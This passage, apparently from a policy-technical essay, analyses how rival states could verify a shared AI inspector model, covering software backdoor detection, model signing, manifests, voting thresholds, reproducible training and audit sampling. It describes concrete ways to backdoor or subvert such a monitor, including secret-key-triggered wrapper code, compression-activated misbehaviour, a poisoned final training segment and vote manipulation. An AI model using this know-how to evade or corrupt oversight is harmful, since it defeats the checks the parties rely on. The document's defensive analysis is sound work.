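*Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) describes Lily, a tool that runs the program instead of reading its code. It fuzzes the new version for ten minutes, feeding it many automatically varied inputs, and records which kinds of request the program makes to the operating system. Lily raises an alarm only if an input causes a combination of requests that is unusual for the new version and does not occur when the old version gets the same input.

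For example, in 2011 an attacker put a backdoor in vsFTPd, a file-transfer program, that gave a remote command line to anyone whose username contained a smiley face. When the fuzzer happens to try such a name, the backdoored version opens a network connection and starts a command line. It never does this for ordinary names, and the old version doesn't do it even for a name with a smiley face. Lily then shows the reviewer seven suspicious lines out of the 1,407 that changed.

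Kokkonis and colleagues tested Lily on 13 backdoors in widely used programs, three from real attacks and ten invented. They repeated each test 20 times because fuzzing is partly random. Lily caught the backdoor in 90% of runs on single changes and 83% of runs on whole releases. It raised false alarms in 0.2% of runs on harmless changes and 4.3% of runs on harmless releases. Almost all the false alarms on releases came from two versions of one audio library, which set off an alarm in every run.

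The xz backdoor was not among the 13, and Lily would probably have missed it because the backdoor responded only to a command made with the attacker's private key, which a fuzzer has no realistic chance of guessing. Kokkonis and colleagues argue that code the fuzzer can't reach may attract attention, because projects track how much of their code fuzz tests cover. But in their sample of changes, the fuzzer reached only about 32% of the changed lines on average, so unreached code would hardly stand out. They expect better test setups to raise that figure.

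Lily learns what is normal from a collection of inputs, and an attacker can also add inputs to it that will trigger a future backdoor. In a simulation of this attack, detection fell to 54% for changes and 46% for releases. A stricter mode restored detection but raised false alarms to about 3% for changes and 18% for releases. Maintainers can also skip automated checks on many projects, and Jia Tan turned off a feature of xz in Google's fuzzing service. The team suggests that the company hosting the repository run Lily, so that a malicious maintainer can't switch it off.

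Differences in false-alarm rates matter a lot because malicious changes are so rare. The table uses an invented figure of one malicious change, release or update in 10,000. The last row gives the results that Kokkonis and colleagues report for an earlier tool by Ganz and colleagues, which looks for unusual behaviour by contributors. Each tool was tested on different attacks, so the rates are only roughly comparable.

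| Check | Attacks detected | False-alarm rate | False alarms for each attack found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lily, single changes | 90% | 0.2% | About 22 |
| Lily, whole releases | 83% | 4.3% | About 520 |
| Udeshi and colleagues, finished programs | 64% | 4% to 9% | About 600 to 1,400 |
| Ganz and colleagues, contributor behaviour | 79% | 10.75% | About 1,400 |

A maintainer could reasonably check 22 alarms to find one backdoor, especially if each alarm points to a dozen lines or fewer, but few volunteers would work through a thousand. Participants in the government meeting already compared the output of security tools to a firehose, and suspected that vendors have an incentive to report too much to seem useful.

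### Proofs that a computer can check

Reviewers and fuzzers examine only some of what a program might do. A mathematical proof can show that a program has a certain property for every possible input, as long as the property can be stated formally. Anyone can run a small program that checks each step of the proof and rejects false ones, so users don't have to trust whoever wrote the code or the proof.

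Such proofs have traditionally taken too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. Language models may reduce this work, and Hamer and colleagues report that participants in the government meeting listed generating assurance proofs as one use for the models.

A proof might show that a program cannot make a memory error on any input up to a set size, as long as the program does only one thing at a time. When those conditions hold, the proof protects against memory errors like the use-after-free bugs Wu and Lu planted much better than human review does. But it doesn't cover programs that do several things at once, where the kernel's reviewers had their lowest catch rate. It also doesn't rule out a secret password, which can let an intruder in without any memory error. And a proof about the source code of xz would not have covered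 the backdoor, which entered the library as precompiled code during the build.

Somebody therefore has to read the statement the proof establishes and decide whether it is the right one. This usually takes much less time than reading the program, but a malicious maintainer could try to weaken the statement instead of the code. For a shared inspector, the parties could ask for a proof that the surrounding code passes every file to the model and sends a notice whenever the score reaches the threshold, and each of the five could run the proof checker on its own machine. Proving that the weights give the right score is much harder, because the parties would first need an exact definition of which records reveal a breach, and if they could write one, they would have less need for a trained model.

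## Signing, logging and voting on inspector weights

Signatures and logs work on an inspector's weights much as they do on ordinary software. Five rival parties would still have to decide which other files a signature must cover and whose signatures should count.

### How model signing works

A published model is usually a folder containing the weights, often split over several files, along with settings and a tokenizer, which divides text into the pieces the model reads. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format for signing the whole folder at once. OpenSSF is an industry foundation for open-source security.

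1. The publisher's computer calculates a hash of every file.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the result as a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.
4. The user's computer hashes the downloaded files, compares the results with the manifest, and checks the signature.

The signature file reuses formats from ordinary software. *Sentry* (2025) describes an in-toto statement inside a signed envelope, which is held in a Sigstore bundle with the certificates or public key needed to check the signature.

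A publisher can sign with its own key or through Sigstore. With Sigstore, the training job signs and logs the model much as an npm release job does with a package. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the publisher can then watch the log for models that a rogue insider has signed in its name. Without witnesses, the log's operator can still show one victim a different history, so Google overstates the protection when it says that the log makes split views impossible and that every user therefore gets the same model. The five parties could each run a witness for the inspector's log.

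More importantly, Google says its guarantee holds only if "the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised". An intruder who swaps training examples during the run, as SUNSPOT swapped a source file, ends up with a properly signed model. The later the publisher signs, the more chances an intruder has to tamper with the model first. NVIDIA signs its models after training, optimisation and packaging, just before publishing them, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which the model-sharing site Kaggle automatically signed each model at upload, under the uploader's identity. Someone who had stolen the uploader's account would also have got a valid signature.

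Large publishers have adopted the format. The OpenSSF project released [version 1.0 of its signing software](#) in April 2025.

NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and IBM reports in *Granite 4 bets big on small models* that it signs every version of Granite 4.0. IBM still calls signing experimental in *Granite trust, safety and security*, which also covers the newer Granite 5.0. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many public models are signed or how many users check the signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that operators still have to set up signature checks on model downloads by hand. The parties could avoid this weakness by building the check into the sealed hardware, which would refuse to load an unsigned inspector.

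### What the manifest has to cover

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported xAI's explanation that somebody had made an unauthorised change and bypassed the company's review process. According to the company statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, the change was to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each request. A signature on the weights would have stayed valid. xAI responded by publishing its prompts, which lets outsiders review them but doesn't prove that the servers use the published version.

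Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, built a stealthier version of this attack and tested it on fifteen models. They altered only a settings file and the wrapper, the code that prepares a model's input and processes its output. The altered wrapper changes the model's answer only if two checks pass, one of which needs a secret key that somebody supplies when the program runs. Signing prevents an outsider from slipping in such files only if it covers the whole bundle.

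Signing the whole bundle would help less against a malicious maintainer, who could add the hidden checks before anyone signs. All five sites would then hold identical, properly signed files, but C could switch on the hidden behaviour at its own site by supplying the secret key. The manifest therefore has to fix the run-time settings too, and the code has to ignore any others.

Compression creates another gap, because users run a compressed file instead of the one the developer signed. Publishers often make these files by storing each weight with fewer bits so that a model fits on cheaper hardware. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 popular repositories of compressed models. None recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the compression and get the same file. Even in four repositories that disclosed most of their inputs, the researchers could not reproduce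 any of the main compressed files from the published information. After they worked out two missing details, a compiler setting and the exact recipe for each part of the model, seven of eight files matched on ordinary PC processors.

The parties could record those details and compress the weights themselves. But as Liu and Tsai acknowledge, a faithful compression of maliciously prepared weights is still malicious. The parties would have to test the compressed inspector they intend to run, because an attacker can design full weights that behave well until somebody compresses them.

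No published standard specifies what an inspector's manifest should contain. The following list is inferred from these cases and from how such models work.

| Component | What a change could do while the main weights stay identical |
|---|---|
| Adapter, a small set of extra weights that the program adds to the main ones | Lower the score of any record that contains a chosen phrase |
| Compressed weights | Miss breaches that the full weights catch |
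| Tokenizer | Garble a technical term so that the model no longer recognises it |
| Prompt | Tell the model to treat a certain kind of project as routine maintenance |
| Rule text | Define a "training run" so that it excludes work spread over several sites |
| Reporting threshold | Set it above 1, which no score can reach |
| Running code | Skip a folder, or report "no breach" whatever the score |
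| Run-time settings | Activate a hidden branch of the code at one site |

In the earlier formula, the model computes a score *s*(*x*; *w*, *r*) from the records *x*, the weights *w* and the rule text *r*. If the model has an adapter *a*, the machine calculates with a compressed form of *w* + *a*, so a hash of *w* alone doesn't determine the score. The manifest should therefore include everything used to compute the score except *x*.

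The parties also need evidence that the machine is running the listed files. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) presents a prototype inspector that comes close to providing this. It examines private files inside sealed hardware and can answer only true, false, unsure or error. The hardware signs a hash of the program it has loaded, and everyone can read the program's source. But the current prototype sends questions to an outside language model, such as GPT or Gemini, which the inspected party chooses. The hash doesn't cover that model, so the model's weights could change without changing the hash. Rowstron's design also allows a smaller model to run inside the hardware. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a signed record that includes hashes of both the weights and the audit code.

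*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) sets a stricter test for ordinary code, under which users should trust a program only if its source is signed, is publicly logged, and reproduces the running program when rebuilt. The parties could meet the first two conditions for weights with existing tools, but the third would require them to repeat the training. The inspector's hardware is also a weakness because it would be on C's premises, and MIRI, a research institute that studies AI risk, warns in its *Summary* (2026) that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by well-resourced states.

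### Three, four or five signatures

The most detailed published work on votes of this kind concerns AI chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes attaching to each chip a secure processor that would enforce rules agreed on by states and accept new rules only with the right signatures. In its basic design, every major state or bloc must sign. It also considers *k*-of-*n* votes, but predicts that major states would insist on a veto, because without one, the others could pass a rule that slows down the chips a state mainly uses. A companion paper, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), suggests requiring different numbers of signatures for different types of update.

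Nobody has held such a vote on an inspector, so applying these ideas to the five parties is inference. Under a *k*-of-5 rule, any *k* parties can impose an update. Any 6 − *k* can block one, because they leave at most *k* − 1 to sign it. (The chip proposal gives the blocking number as *n* − *k*, which is one too few. Two refusals do not stop a 3-of-5 vote.)

Two invented cases show the choice the parties would face. In the first, C has hidden a backdoor in an update and votes for the update, and each of the other four parties has a 70% chance of missing the backdoor and signing. In the second, the inspector needs an urgent fix for a flaw that C is exploiting. C refuses to sign, and each of the others has a 90% chance of signing in time. The calculation assumes that the other four act independently.

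| Signatures required | Parties needed to block | Chance that C's backdoor passes | Chance that the urgent fix passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 92% | 95% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 65% | 66% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 24% | 0% |

Requiring three signatures lets the parties repair the inspector quickly, but C then needs only two others to miss its backdoor. Three parties could also openly impose an inspector that ignores their own projects. Requiring five prevents anyone from imposing an inspector on the others, but C can then block the repair indefinitely by refusing to sign.

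A threshold of four looks like a sensible compromise, but alliances could undermine it. If the parties split into a bloc of three and a bloc of two, a 3-of-5 rule gives the larger bloc control, while a 4-of-5 rule gives each bloc a veto. The parties could accept a lower threshold if they were good at examining weights. If each missed only 10% of backdoors, C's update would pass a 3-of-5 vote about 5% of the time and a 4-of-5 vote about 0.4% of the time.

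A vote also needs a log. Under a 3-of-5 rule, C could sign one version with A and B and a different version with D and E, both with the same version number, and both would be valid. If the sealed hardware accepted only versions in a witnessed log, all five parties could see that two versions existed.

### Vetoes and urgent fixes

C could keep an outdated inspector in service by refusing to sign a new release. This would have the same effect as a freeze attack, but C would not have to steal a key or interfere with a network. C could even seem responsible by saying that its experts need more time to study the weights.

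Expiry dates would make the delay obvious, but they can't force C to sign. Under the chip proposal, AI chips lock down when their rules expire, which gives most owners a strong reason to agree on new ones. But a party with something to hide would want an inspector to shut down, so expiry would give it a reason not to sign. The agreement would need to attach a consequence to expiry that C wants to avoid, such as visits from human inspectors until a new version is running. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes other sources of evidence that could fill the gap, including whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence.

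The chip proposal handles deadlock by letting a majority extend the current rules, which might otherwise expire after three months. For an inspector, an extension would keep inspections going but leave the flaw in place. Three parties could also abuse this option by voting for a new version, then secretly signing an extension and using the old version at their own sites. *Technical Options* points out that a signature easily proves somebody approved an update, but proving that nobody did would probably take evidence from every device that holds the signing key. The parties could avoid this problem by making an extension valid only once it appears in the shared log.

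There may be a better way to handle emergencies, though no published proposal seems to have tested it. Three parties could have the power to add a second model temporarily, while removing the old one would take four or five. The code would send a notice if either model's score reached the threshold:

max(*s*ₒₗ𝒹, *s*ₙₑ𝓌) ≥ *t*

C alone could not block the addition. Even if the new model had a backdoor, it could not suppress a notice from the old one, so the three parties could do less harm than if they could replace the inspector outright.

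Adding models increases false alarms. If each model wrongly flags 1% of inspections, independently of the others, ten models together would wrongly flag almost 10%. A malicious addition could also leak secrets through deliberate false alarms. Emergency models should therefore expire after a few weeks unless the parties adopt them in an ordinary vote, and the limit on the number of notices should apply to all the models together.

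### Who prepares the update

Somebody has to collect the new examples, retrain the model and put a candidate to the vote. War on the Rocks published a proposal for a technical secretariat, governed jointly by the parties, that would compare records of chip use with inventories and ask for access when something looked wrong. Such a secretariat would be an obvious choice to retrain an inspector too. If no one else were allowed to, it would have a great deal of power even under a 5-of-5 rule.

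An official there who wants to protect C's method of hiding a training run could leave examples of it out of every training set. If the parties reject a candidate, they keep the old inspector, which also misses the method. All five can therefore vote honestly every time and never get to vote for an inspector that catches C. The official could also combine a badly needed repair with a slightly narrower definition of a breach, so the parties must accept both or neither.

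Difficulty hiring engineers would make this risk worse. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) estimates that inspectors at the international nuclear and chemical weapons agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A secretariat that couldn't match those salaries might borrow engineers from the parties' own laboratories. C could then place a capable and helpful person in the secretariat for years, much as the xz attacker joined a project that needed help.

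Several rules would reduce the secretariat's power, though these too are inferences. Any party could be allowed to submit its own candidate, or to add examples that the secretariat may not remove without recording a reason. The parties could vote separately on weights, rule text and threshold. They could also pay two teams to prepare candidates independently, then investigate records on which the two models disagree. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action, to prevent verification from concentrating power. The same reasoning supports sharing control over how candidates are prepared before the vote.

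### Never updating, or going back

The parties could avoid malicious updates altogether by permanently freezing the inspector's weights. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, discusses a similar idea for weapons that contain AI, because a state could pass verification and then change the software. Speculative hardware could tie one model to one device so that neither works with anything else, but this would also rule out honest updates, which they call a major technical and political problem. Any backdoor in the first version would also be permanent. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so a frozen inspector would probably be useful only for a short agreement or a very simple rule.

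Going back to an earlier version is useful once somebody finds a backdoor in the current one. But C might also propose a return to version 4 because C has learned to fool that version. This suggests that an ordinary return should need as many signatures as an update. Three signatures could be enough if somebody has demonstrated the backdoor to the others and the old version is only a stopgap.

The parties would also want to reinspect whatever the corrupted version had cleared. Rowstron's design would help, because the inspected party hashes every file at the start of an inspection and the final certificate depends on those hashes. The agreement would have to require C to keep the files, so that a repaired inspector could confirm that they matched the hashes.

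### A separate inspector for each party

Each party could instead train its own inspector and run it at the other four sites. A would inspect C with its own model, so a backdoor that C had planted in B's model would not affect A's inspection. The parties would not need to vote on weights, and C could not block an improvement as long as the agreement required it to load new versions.

C would worry instead that A's model might search for military secrets and signal what it finds. The code around the model could limit this. Lawfare notes that all parties can read inspection code "down to the byte", and C could check, without understanding A's weights, that the code lets out only one bit a week. But four inspectors together could reveal up to 208 bits a year, compared with 52 for one shared inspector. If each had a 1% chance of a false alarm in any inspection, C would face at least one false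 alarm nearly 4% of the time.

Past treaties offer precedents for both arrangements. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues used a database at Uppsala University to analyse 99 verification mechanisms from arms control agreements made between 1959 and 2015. The states inspected each other under 58 of the 61 mechanisms in two-state agreements. Under a 1987 treaty, for example, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah.

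In agreements among more states, the parties inspected each other under 53% of the mechanisms, a body created by the treaty did so under 26%, and an existing outside body under 21%. Across all agreements, these two kinds of body handled only about a fifth of the mechanisms but 9 of the 13 challenge inspections, which a party can demand when it suspects a breach.

These figures show what states were willing to sign, not which inspectors were better at catching violations. Thirteen challenge inspections are also a small sample, and mechanisms from the same treaty aren't independent. Still, Andersson Sundén and colleagues plausibly argue that an institution's neutrality makes its findings harder for a government to dismiss as political. If A's own inspector accused C, C could say that A had trained it to do so. The researchers also observe that states tend not to demand a challenge inspection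 when the suspected violator has a powerful protector, and they recommend automatic triggers. A shared inspector could provide such a trigger, since no party would have to make the accusation.

The parties could combine the two approaches by running a shared inspector alongside their own. A notice from the shared model would lead directly to a visit, while a notice from any of the others would lead only to a request for an explanation. This would protect the parties from a corrupted update only if the models were independent. Training a capable model is expensive, so all five might start from the same public weights, and a backdoor in those weights could survive in every inspector. Smaller parties might also borrow an ally's model, leaving only two or three distinct models among the five inspectors.

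## Repeating a training run to check it

The five parties can sign and log an inspector's weights without knowing how those weights were produced. To check, a party could repeat the declared training and compare hashes, as Debian's rebuilders do with packages. This works only if two honest runs give exactly the same weights, which they usually don't. Researchers have made a lot of progress on this problem since 2024. Each party could probably now afford to repeat a small inspector's fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model to a particular job.

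### Why honest runs differ

Computers store a network's numbers with limited precision, so they round the result of almost every addition. In 32-bit arithmetic, the numbers a computer can represent near 100,000,000 are 8 apart. If it adds 1 to 100,000,000, it gets 100,000,000 again, and subtracting 100,000,000 leaves 0. If it instead subtracts first and then adds 1, it gets 1.

Training consists largely of long sums, and many things can change the order in which the numbers are added. A GPU, the type of chip that does most AI training, splits a sum among thousands of small processing units, and different types of GPU split it differently. Some programs add partial results in whatever order they arrive, so the same machine can give different answers on two runs. Software also chooses among several ways of doing a calculation, partly by timing them. The number of GPUs matters too, as *Deterministic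 Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) shows for AI models split across several chips.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists several causes besides order. Some chips round once when they multiply and add, while others round twice. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, but NVIDIA's normally keep them. Different chips draw different random numbers from the same starting seed. Changing the number of GPUs can also change the order in which the model sees its examples.

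These differences can grow large. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 8 billion weights on AMD and NVIDIA chips, with the same examples in the same order, using each vendor's standard routines for the heaviest calculations. The training error on the two chips differed from the first step onward. The median gap over 200 steps was 0.75% on web text and 1.19% on computer code, and the largest was 20%. An auditor who compared hashes would have found a mismatch even though nobody had cheated.

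Most training software has a "deterministic" mode that gives the same result each time on the same machine. According to *DASH* (2026), companies increasingly train this way, although the mode can slow one widely used routine by up to 37.9%. Rival parties would use different machines, so they need results that also match across hardware.

### From close matches to identical weights

An early proposal, proof-of-learning (2021), allowed for differences between repeated runs. The trainer saved copies of the weights at intervals, called checkpoints, and an auditor repeated parts of the run to see whether the results were close enough to the saved ones. But any tolerance gives a dishonest trainer some opportunity to cheat. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that nobody could make the method provably robust without a better theory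 of how training works.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, removed the need for a tolerance. Trainer and auditor both calculate with extra precision and then round. They usually round to the same number, but results from two chips can fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so the trainer records which way it rounded and the auditor copies that choice where necessary. The method gave identical weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU, for an image model with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. For the language model, the trainer also had to store about 20 megabytes of rounding choices per step, though the auditor needed only about 20 of them.

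A year later, *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) introduced RepOps, a library that does every sum in a fixed order and needs no such record. It worked on one GPU at a time. Donaghy and colleagues, also at the company Gensyn, extended it to a cluster and trained a complete model with 1.61 billion weights on 400 billion tokens (word fragments). They fixed the order of the training examples and of the sums between machines, and published a hash for every step. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer, including a Mac, and should get the same hash.

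Rhyner and colleagues instead avoid rounding, so the order of addition doesn't matter. They train with 4-bit numbers, whose products are whole multiples of a small unit. A 32-bit sum of these products stays exact as long as no intermediate total needs more than 24 binary digits. (The example with 100,000,000 goes wrong because 100,000,001 needs 27.) Their software runs a quick check that guarantees many sums stay within this limit, and uses a slower exact method for the rest. On web text, 99.2% of the main calculations' results needed no more than 24 digits.

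The model's weights and the rest of its training state matched bit for bit on AMD and NVIDIA chips after 200 steps. They also matched when the team moved a run between one, two and four AMD GPUs. This is strong evidence that the method works across hardware, but 200 steps is a short run and four GPUs is a small cluster. The slowdown also depends on the data, since steps took 16% to 22% longer on computer code than on web text.

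An inspector's scores should be repeatable too. If one machine calculates 0.79999 and another 0.80001, only one of them will issue a notice at a threshold of 0.8. In a test by Rhyner and colleagues using ordinary 4-bit software, all 32 of a model's answers changed when they grouped the questions in fours and used four GPUs instead of one. None changed with their own software. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes another method that gave identical answers in 1,000 runs, and *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results across three generations of NVIDIA GPU for one major part of the calculation. With repeatable scores, a party that disputed a notice could ask for exactly the same inspection again.

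| Experiment | Weights in the model | Hardware | Cost of repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, Arun and colleagues | 1 billion | One NVIDIA A100 or older T4 | 67% or 374% more time |
| Fine-tuning, Arun and colleagues | 8 billion | One A100 | 126% more time |
| Complete pretraining, Donaghy and colleagues | 1.61 billion | 48 NVIDIA H100s | 5.2 times as long |
| Training steps, Rhyner and colleagues | 8 to 14 billion | One to four AMD MI350Xs | 12% to 60% more time on larger inputs, up to 77% on smaller ones |
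| Running a model, *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* | 8 billion | GPUs | 61.5% less output per second, later about 34% |

The slowdowns are only roughly comparable, because each team used different standard software as its baseline. Still, repeatable training no longer has to take several times as long as ordinary training.

### Repeating a random sample

An auditor who can't afford the whole run can repeat part of it. *SciCheck* (2026) sets out one procedure:

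1. The trainer divides the run into segments. For each, it records the weights at the start and end, and which examples it used.
2. It combines the hashes of these records in a Merkle tree, as a transparency log does, and publishes the root.
3. The auditor draws segments using a random number that did not exist until the root was public, so the trainer can't know in advance which ones to do honestly.
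4. The auditor loads the starting weights of each chosen segment, repeats the training, and compares the result with the recorded end.

*SciCheck* still accepts results that differ by less than a set tolerance. If the auditor's software reproduced results exactly, the auditor could compare hashes instead, and a cheat could no longer hide small changes within the tolerance.

Suppose a run has 10,000 segments and the auditor repeats 500 of them, or 5%, chosen at random. If a cheat altered one segment, the auditor has a 95% chance of missing it. If the cheat altered 20, the chance of missing all of them is about 0.95²⁰, or 36%. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the 20, the auditor would have to repeat about 1,400 segments. To have the same chance of catching a single altered segment, the auditor would have to repeat 9,500.

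Random checks are much more likely to expose a trainer who skipped half the work than one who tampered with a single segment, and a cheat may need only one. He could train a backdoored model elsewhere and swap in its weights during the last segment. An auditor should therefore always repeat the end of the run and any segment in which the weights moved unusually far, as well as a random sample. That would push the cheat towards smaller changes spread over more segments, which a random sample is more likely to catch. But Donaghy and colleagues warn that a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, and those might fit into a segment that looks ordinary.

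If each of the five parties drew its own 500 segments, all five would still miss a single altered segment 77% of the time. Dividing the work would be better. If every segment were assigned to two parties, each party would repeat 4,000 segments, and every segment would be checked by at least one honest party as long as only one party was dishonest. Donaghy and colleagues plan to divide the checking of their own run similarly, with many volunteers each certifying individual steps. Until volunteers have covered every step, the published hashes are only the company's own account of the run.

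*Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a record that an auditor could check from start to finish with much less work than repeating the run, although the work would still grow with the run's length. One of its optional safeguards relies on the check being hard to evade without changing how well the model performs on its training data. This is less reassuring against a backdoor, because whoever plants one tries to leave ordinary performance unchanged. Baker and colleagues list as unsolved the related problem of detecting data and code designed to fool an auditor who repeats only part of a run.

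### Settling a disagreement with one calculation

Suppose all five parties repeat the whole run, and E gets a different hash from the other four. E might have made a mistake, or the other four might be lying. The method that Arun and colleagues call Verde can settle this without another full run:

1. Each side publishes the hashes of, for example, 20 checkpoints. The first mismatch shows which part of the run they disagree about.
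2. Both sides repeat that part with more closely spaced checkpoints, and continue until they have found the first training step on which they differ.
3. They publish hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in that step, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. They then look for the first operation where they disagree.
4. If they agree on its inputs but not on its output, a referee does the operation and sees who is right. Other kinds of disagreement, such as about which operation comes next, are easier to settle.

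With 20 checkpoints at each level, the two sides repeat less than 6% of the run, and with 100, about 1%. More checkpoints take more storage, from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes for a model with 8 billion weights. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources it takes to run the model.

This would suit rival parties well. One operation is so little work that each party could repeat it on its own machine, so they wouldn't have to agree on a trusted referee. E would also win if it were honest and the other four were lying, whereas the four could outvote E under a rule that required three or four signatures. But at least one honest party has to repeat the entire run, since otherwise there is no disagreement to settle.

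The parties could also all get the same wrong answer if they used the same corrupted software, as rebuilders can when they share a compiler. RepOps is one company's proprietary library, so rivals would probably want to inspect it or write their own version. They could also use chips from different manufacturers, now that Rhyner and colleagues have matched results across two manufacturers' chips. If one manufacturer's chips altered the calculation, the hashes would differ.

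### Proofs that hide the data

A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer convince others that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data it used. In principle, such a proof could replace the repeat run. The auditor would have to trust the cryptography and the software that checks the proof, but would not have to trust the trainer or own powerful hardware.

The problem is how much work the trainer must do. Arun and colleagues estimated in 2025 that producing such a proof took at least 10,000 times as much work as the calculation itself. Srivastava and colleagues compared their own method with a proof system that took 22 minutes for one training step of an image model with 10 million weights, while theirs took 6 seconds for both training and auditing. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out that existing proofs cover every step, so the trainer's work grows in proportion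 to the length of the run, and they are looking for a way to avoid this.

Researchers have extended proofs of fine-tuning to larger models by keeping most of the weights fixed. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves the training of an adapter this way. For a model with 13 billion weights, one step on one example took up to 249 seconds to prove, plus up to 554 seconds to prepare the cryptographic commitments. Checking the proof took less than 4 seconds. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step for a similar approach, which also ties the proof to the declared data.

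Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider proofs of full training too computationally demanding for large language models, so in *zkLLMPoT* they prove a finished model's test score instead. The trainer commits to the model, the auditor then chooses test questions, and the trainer proves the model's score on them. Committing first stops the trainer from switching models or preparing for the questions. The main calculations take 131 seconds to prove for a model with 13 billion weights. The test would not expose a backdoor unless the auditor happened to include the trigger.

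### Hardware that vouches for the run

The parties could also train the inspector inside sealed hardware that signs a statement of which program it ran. If that program hashes its training data and finished weights, the statement connects the two. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on recent chips. The processor and the GPU each produce a signed report, and the GPU releases the session's encryption keys only after the reports pass a check. These chips also encrypt the links between GPUs. NVIDIA's previous generation left those links and the GPU's own memory unprotected, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025).

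Older equipment can offer a weaker version. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes keeping the model and the random numbers in a small sealed area of an ordinary processor, which sends the heavy calculations to unprotected GPUs and repeats a random sample of them. As before, the sampling may miss a single false result.

Srivastava and colleagues warn that sealed hardware loses all its guarantees if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU, and whoever hosts the training would have plenty of time to try. The parties might therefore accept a statement signed by the hardware as extra evidence, but a repeat run on their own machines would be stronger evidence.

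| Method | Cost | Largest demonstration | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat everything | One more run, with repeatable software for both | 1.61 billion weights from start to finish | Its own hardware and software |
| Repeat a sample | A share of a run, plus stored checkpoints | 1.61 billion weights, with any step open to replay | That a cheat altered more than a few segments |
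| Referee a disagreement | At least two full runs, plus 1% to 6% | Speed tests of the repeatable operations with up to 8 billion weights | That at least one trainer is honest |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Up to about 13 minutes per one-example step | 13 billion weights, adapter only | The cryptography, the proof software and the original model |
| Sealed hardware | No comparable figure for a large training run | Published tests concentrate on running models | The manufacturer, and that nobody has stolen a key |

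### What a repeat would cost

Rhyner and colleagues report that a training step on 16,384 tokens took 0.992 seconds with their repeatable software, using four GPUs and a model with 14 billion weights. Suppose the inspector is that size, and the parties fine-tune it on 100,000 example records of 4,096 tokens each, going through the set three times. At the reported speed, the 75,000 steps would take four GPUs roughly 21 hours. The table assumes a price of $5 per GPU-hour.

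| Run | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the inspector | 83 | About $400 |
| Pretraining OPEN-1B | 32,000 | About $160,000 |
| Pretraining a large model on 10,000 GPUs for 90 days | 21.6 million | About $108 million |

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. The last row is an invented example of a run that fits what Baker and colleagues call large-scale, with thousands of chips running for several months. GPU-hours on different chips aren't equivalent, but the first and last rows differ by a factor of about 260,000, so the comparison can tolerate a large error. Even if the inspector needed a hundred times as much fine-tuning, each party could repeat it for about $40,000. The engineers who set up the run and read the training examples would probably cost more than the computing.

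Repeating the large pretraining run would cost $108 million, and repeating a 5% sample would cost $5.4 million. Neither figure includes the slowdown from software that makes runs repeatable, which the original trainer would also have had to use. At the slowest speed that Liao and colleagues report, a zero-knowledge proof of the inspector's fine-tuning would take a single GPU more than seven years for 300,000 one-example steps, and it would cover only an adapter.

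Every party that repeats the training run gets the inspector's weights, which would help C learn to fool the inspector. The parties could avoid this by repeating the run inside sealed hardware that reveals only the final hash, but they would then depend on the hardware again.

### Poisoned examples reproduce exactly

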